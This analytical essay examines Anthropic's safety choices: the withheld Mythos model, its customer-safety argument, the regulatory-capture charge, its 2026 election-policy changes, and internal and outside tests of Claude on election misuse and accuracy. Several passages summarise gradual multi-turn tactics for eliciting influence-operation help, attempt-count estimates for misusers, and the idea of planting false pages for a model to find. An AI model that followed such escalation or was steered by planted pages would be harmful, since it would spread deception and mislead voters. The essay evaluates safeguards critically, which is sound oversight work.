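The possibility that Amodei had described with "Claude 7" became real in 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make its first Mythos-class model generally available because of what she called "the potential for cyber warfare". Explaining the decision at Stanford, she referred to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to give defenders time to repair software before the model became widely available. She said it would be irresponsible to release Mythos until Anthropic was confident that "all of the patching that needs to be done has been done".

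Delay works better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's makers can release a fix that protects everyone who installs it. People's vulnerability to a biological weapon can't be fixed in the same way. But her standard is impossible to meet literally, because programmers keep introducing new flaws and many organisations are slow to update, so Anthropic has to decide when enough of the important software is safe.

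The delay also helps only until another developer releases a model with similar abilities. That time is still valuable if defenders use it to fix the most dangerous flaws first.

Amodei admitted that customers did not like waiting. She imagined one saying they believed in cyber defence too, "but I really want access to that model".

### Do customers reward safe products?

That remark is in tension with her argument at the WIRED event a few months earlier that the market rewards safety. About 300,000 businesses used Anthropic's products, and she said none of those she had worked with had ever asked her for a less safe one. She joked that no customer wanted the car to crash more. She argued that once businesses build their work around a model that hallucinates less and produces less harmful content, they have no reason to choose a competitor that does worse. Anthropic calls this a "race to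 the top", in which one company's standards lead others to match them. She added that employees want to work for a company that tries not to hurt people.

As evidence, Daniela Amodei said in February 2024 that insurers, healthcare companies and legal services, which are usually slow to adopt new technology, had been among Anthropic's earliest large customers. She attributed this to their need for reliability.

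This argument has the same weakness as her similar one in 2026, which is that misuse mostly harms third parties. In her car comparison they would be pedestrians, and a buyer has less reason to pay for their safety than for the passengers'. Protecting third parties can even inconvenience the customer, if a classifier meant to stop weapon makers sometimes blocks an insurer's harmless questions.

Customers can ask for a less safe product without saying so. A company that wants Mythos before the patching is finished is asking for a riskier release, and so is a biologist who wants fewer blocked questions, though both requests may be reasonable. Kaplan wanted to keep ASL-3 from making Claude less useful than its rivals, which suggests that Anthropic feels this pressure from customers.

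The scaling policy can give Anthropic a commercial reason to build safeguards even where customers don't provide one. If Anthropic refuses to sell a model until its safeguards are ready, it loses money when they are late. Anthropic made this argument to TIME in 2025. The strength of this motive depends on how firmly Anthropic holds to that refusal, and the 2026 rewrite of the policy made the refusal less automatic.

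Anthropic has nevertheless continued to hold models back. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The pause is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than its customers' preferences are, because Anthropic gives something up by pausing. It also suggests that the market would not have produced the delay by itself.

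### The charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic's support for regulating AI has led to accusations of self-interest. In 2025 David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's work on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to a speech about AI's dangers by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

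When Levy read her the charge, Amodei said, "I would not describe us as fear mongering." She said Anthropic tried to discuss both the benefits and the risks, and had done so since before it had a product. She rejected the idea that the only choices were doing nothing and doing everything. On startups, she replied that many preferred Claude and that Anthropic was probably helping innovation by selling it to them.

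Her last point does not answer Sacks, because a company can sell to startups that build on its model while supporting rules that burden startups trying to build a rival one. Anthropic gives a better answer in the current version of its scaling policy, which it published after the interview. It recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of the most advanced developers' systems, while trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs.

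Sacks was right that Anthropic has influence. GovAI describes safety frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That influence does not prove a selfish motive, and the charge of fear-mongering depends on whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Its published trial results are evidence against that, since it reported the critical failures in every plan and the laboratory pilot that found no uplift. But Anthropic designed those trials and set their thresholds, and it has withheld some weapons results as too sensitive to publish, so critics cannot fully check its findings.

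## The 2026 US midterms: new rules and an outside test of Claude

Outsiders can check Claude's answers to voters much more easily than Anthropic's weapons research, because election offices publish the right answers. Several groups tested chatbots this way before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Amodei has made no known statement about the midterms. She named election integrity as part of AI safety in the Stanford interview that McDowell published in June, but the rules and safeguard tests came from Anthropic as a company.

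### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

In 2024 Anthropic did not allow anyone to use Claude to campaign or lobby, even honestly. It ended that rule on 15 September 2025. Anthropic said a blanket ban had seemed appropriate while the effect of AI-written material on democracy was unknown, and that it still took the risk seriously. But users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibited only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved "voter and campaign targeting".

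Anthropic rewrote its usage policy again in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across four sections. Anthropic moved those rules into a new section on deceptive campaigns, which applies to political and commercial deception.

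Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the rewrite also lifted the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns. A campaign can now apparently have Claude write a different honest letter to every voter, as long as automated messages sent at scale don't hide their artificial origin.

In its 2025 explanation, Anthropic described the activity it still banned as "misleading or invasive". A targeted message can be invasive without being false, such as an accurate letter that mentions a voter's illness. The current policy covers part of this problem by prohibiting the collection or misuse of private information such as health data. It doesn't stop campaigns from tailoring messages to facts they obtained legitimately, which they did long before AI.

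The new policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote, so the targeting ban still applied during the midterms.

### What Anthropic tested in April

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives results for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 95% | 96% |
| Appropriate responses to 600 single requests | 100% | 99.8% |
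| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
| Web search triggered by midterm questions | 92% | 95% |

For the first test, Anthropic gives Claude prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and scores how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially it responds. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. Anthropic published the method and the data, so other researchers can repeat the test. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so Claude could treat two parties equally well and still get the date of the election wrong.

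Of the 600 single requests, 300 were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and 300 were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude was supposed to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. This design is better than testing refusals alone, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

If Anthropic tried each request once, Sonnet's score means one inappropriate response in 600. Opus made no mistakes, but that doesn't prove it never would. A model that failed on 1% of harmful requests would have about a 5% chance of handling 300 of them without a failure.

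Tests of single requests also miss people who approach a forbidden task gradually. Anthropic therefore simulated longer conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, and both models did worse. Sonnet responded inappropriately in a tenth of cases. If each attempt were independent, someone trying to misuse Sonnet would need seven attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one success, and someone trying to misuse Opus would need twelve.

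The real figures could be higher or lower. Failures may cluster around particular tactics, and an operator who found one that worked could keep using it. But Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is in use, and it can ban someone who keeps trying.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and carry out a multi-step influence operation without human prompting. It ran the test before launching Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, whose general release it delayed. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks.

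The refusals matter most for people who use Claude through Anthropic, while the results without safeguards indicate what someone could do with a similarly capable model that lacked them. Anthropic concluded that even its two strongest models would need substantial human direction. Neither result measures persuasion, because a model could complete every task and produce a network of fake accounts that nobody reads.

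The last test covered questions that honest voters might ask. Claude can answer questions about recent events only by searching the web, so Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, with three variations of each, and counted how often Claude searched. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Anthropic measured how often Claude searched, not whether its answers were correct. Claude may find an outdated page or misread the right one. In 5% to 8% of cases, it didn't search.

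### Outside tests found frequent errors

Two outside groups checked the chatbots' answers, and both found that errors were common. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure combines all four chatbots, so Claude's own rate could be higher or lower. Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate on elections, but that counts any answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so it is a poor guide to whether voters would get a date wrong.

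The second test came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, one of whose specialists had helped Anthropic test Claude in 2024. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated in ways that could have affected somebody's ability to vote. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Another 16% of answers were accurate but left out something useful, such as a key deadline. The 12% is an overall figure, not one for Claude, and it isn't directly comparable with Forum AI's 36%, because Forum AI counted any factual error in election answers, while ISD's figure covers errors that could mislead somebody trying to vote.

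On 14 October Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from Democracy Works, the nonpartisan organisation behind TurboVote, and provide live results, as The News International (2026) reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude*. A maintained database should be more reliable than web search results. Both tests took place before this change.

### Why refusing misuse doesn't prevent wrong answers

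To refuse a harmful request, Claude has to recognise what the user is trying to do. The purpose is clear when someone asks for a hundred fake posts about closed polling stations. That request looks much the same in any state, so Claude doesn't need to know where the polling stations are.

A voter who asks for a registration deadline has no bad purpose, so Claude is right to help, but it needs to give the correct date. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election cycle. A voter who gets last cycle's rule, or a neighbouring state's, can miss the deadline.

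Anthropic's test of 600 requests could miss this kind of error. It measured whether Claude complied with legitimate requests, so a helpful, well-written guide to registering to vote might count as an appropriate response even if it gave the wrong deadline. Claude could therefore get a near-perfect score and still give many wrong answers about voting.

Wrong answers and misuse also differ in scale. Suppose Claude has a million conversations, and 10,000 of them include a question about voting logistics. If 12% of the answers are inaccurate or outdated, the overall rate in ISD's test, 1,200 voters would be misinformed. Even at a tenth of that error rate, there would be 120. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put requests that broke its election rules at about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million. One of those 20 could do more damage than a single wrong answer, since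 a fake news site can have many readers. But a company that worked only on misuse would not address the wrong answers, which are more common.

If Claude looks up voting rules online, somebody can mislead its users by planting false pages for it to find, without asking Claude to break a rule. Anthropic's new policy prohibits using Claude to build such pages, but people can still make them by hand or with another model. This is another reason to prefer an official database.

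Amodei told the Stanford audience that she had sometimes asked an AI tool a question and blindly trusted the reply, a habit that makes wrong answers dangerous. She wanted guardrails that would still allow this but make it harder, so that "you actually have to really be trying to do it". She was discussing how people learn and think, not elections. For voters, a prominent link to an official source is a modest guardrail of this sort, though they can ignore it.

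### How much misuse Anthropic found

Anthropic's figure of 0.002% came from an analysis of 250,000 conversations over one week, and represents about five of them. With so few cases, chance alone could easily have halved or doubled the number, so the figure supports "very rare" but not a precise rate. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%.

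Those shares are a poor measure of organised operations, because a propaganda office that is abroad or uses the developer interface might not appear in a sample of American consumers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers such operations, along with fraud, surveillance and other abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models.

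Anthropic warned that it had selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The selected cases are evidence that serious operators tried to use Claude, but they can't show how many others went undetected.

A month after the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare. More people had used Claude than during any earlier US election. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on the consumer app were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the autumn sample. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But for judicial races and ballot measures, users asked far more often for help deciding how to vote.

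This is understandable, because voters can find plenty of coverage of a Senate race but often very little about a county judge. It also means people rely on Claude's judgement most where they have the least other information to help them catch a mistake. Anthropic's even-handedness test would be more useful here if it included obscure local contests as well as familiar national arguments.

### Amodei's case for sharing information about abuse

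A student at Stanford asked Amodei about the right balance between regulation and innovation. She hoped that companies and regulators would work "hand in hand", because companies see the abuse and regulators know how to write rules that companies can follow and governments can enforce.

She said that companies need room to try things and that some proposed rules make little sense, but she thought even the previous generation of technology could have benefited from slightly more regulation. She hoped above all that the subject would not become politicised, though she feared it already had, and she admitted that her picture of cooperation might be too optimistic.

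Her argument is strong for influence operations. A regulator can see a fake news site, but only Anthropic can see that a propaganda office used Claude to build it. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but the company decides what is appropriate. A regulator that relied on voluntary sharing would learn only about the cases a developer had caught and chosen to pass on. Her argument would therefore support requiring every large developer to disclose how many operations it found and how it looked for them, though she did not propose this.

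Companies have no such advantage when it comes to wrong answers about voting. Election officials know the correct deadlines, and anyone can ask a chatbot about them. Regulators could run a test like ISD's before every election without waiting for information from Anthropic, and could include the developer interface that other companies' products depend on.
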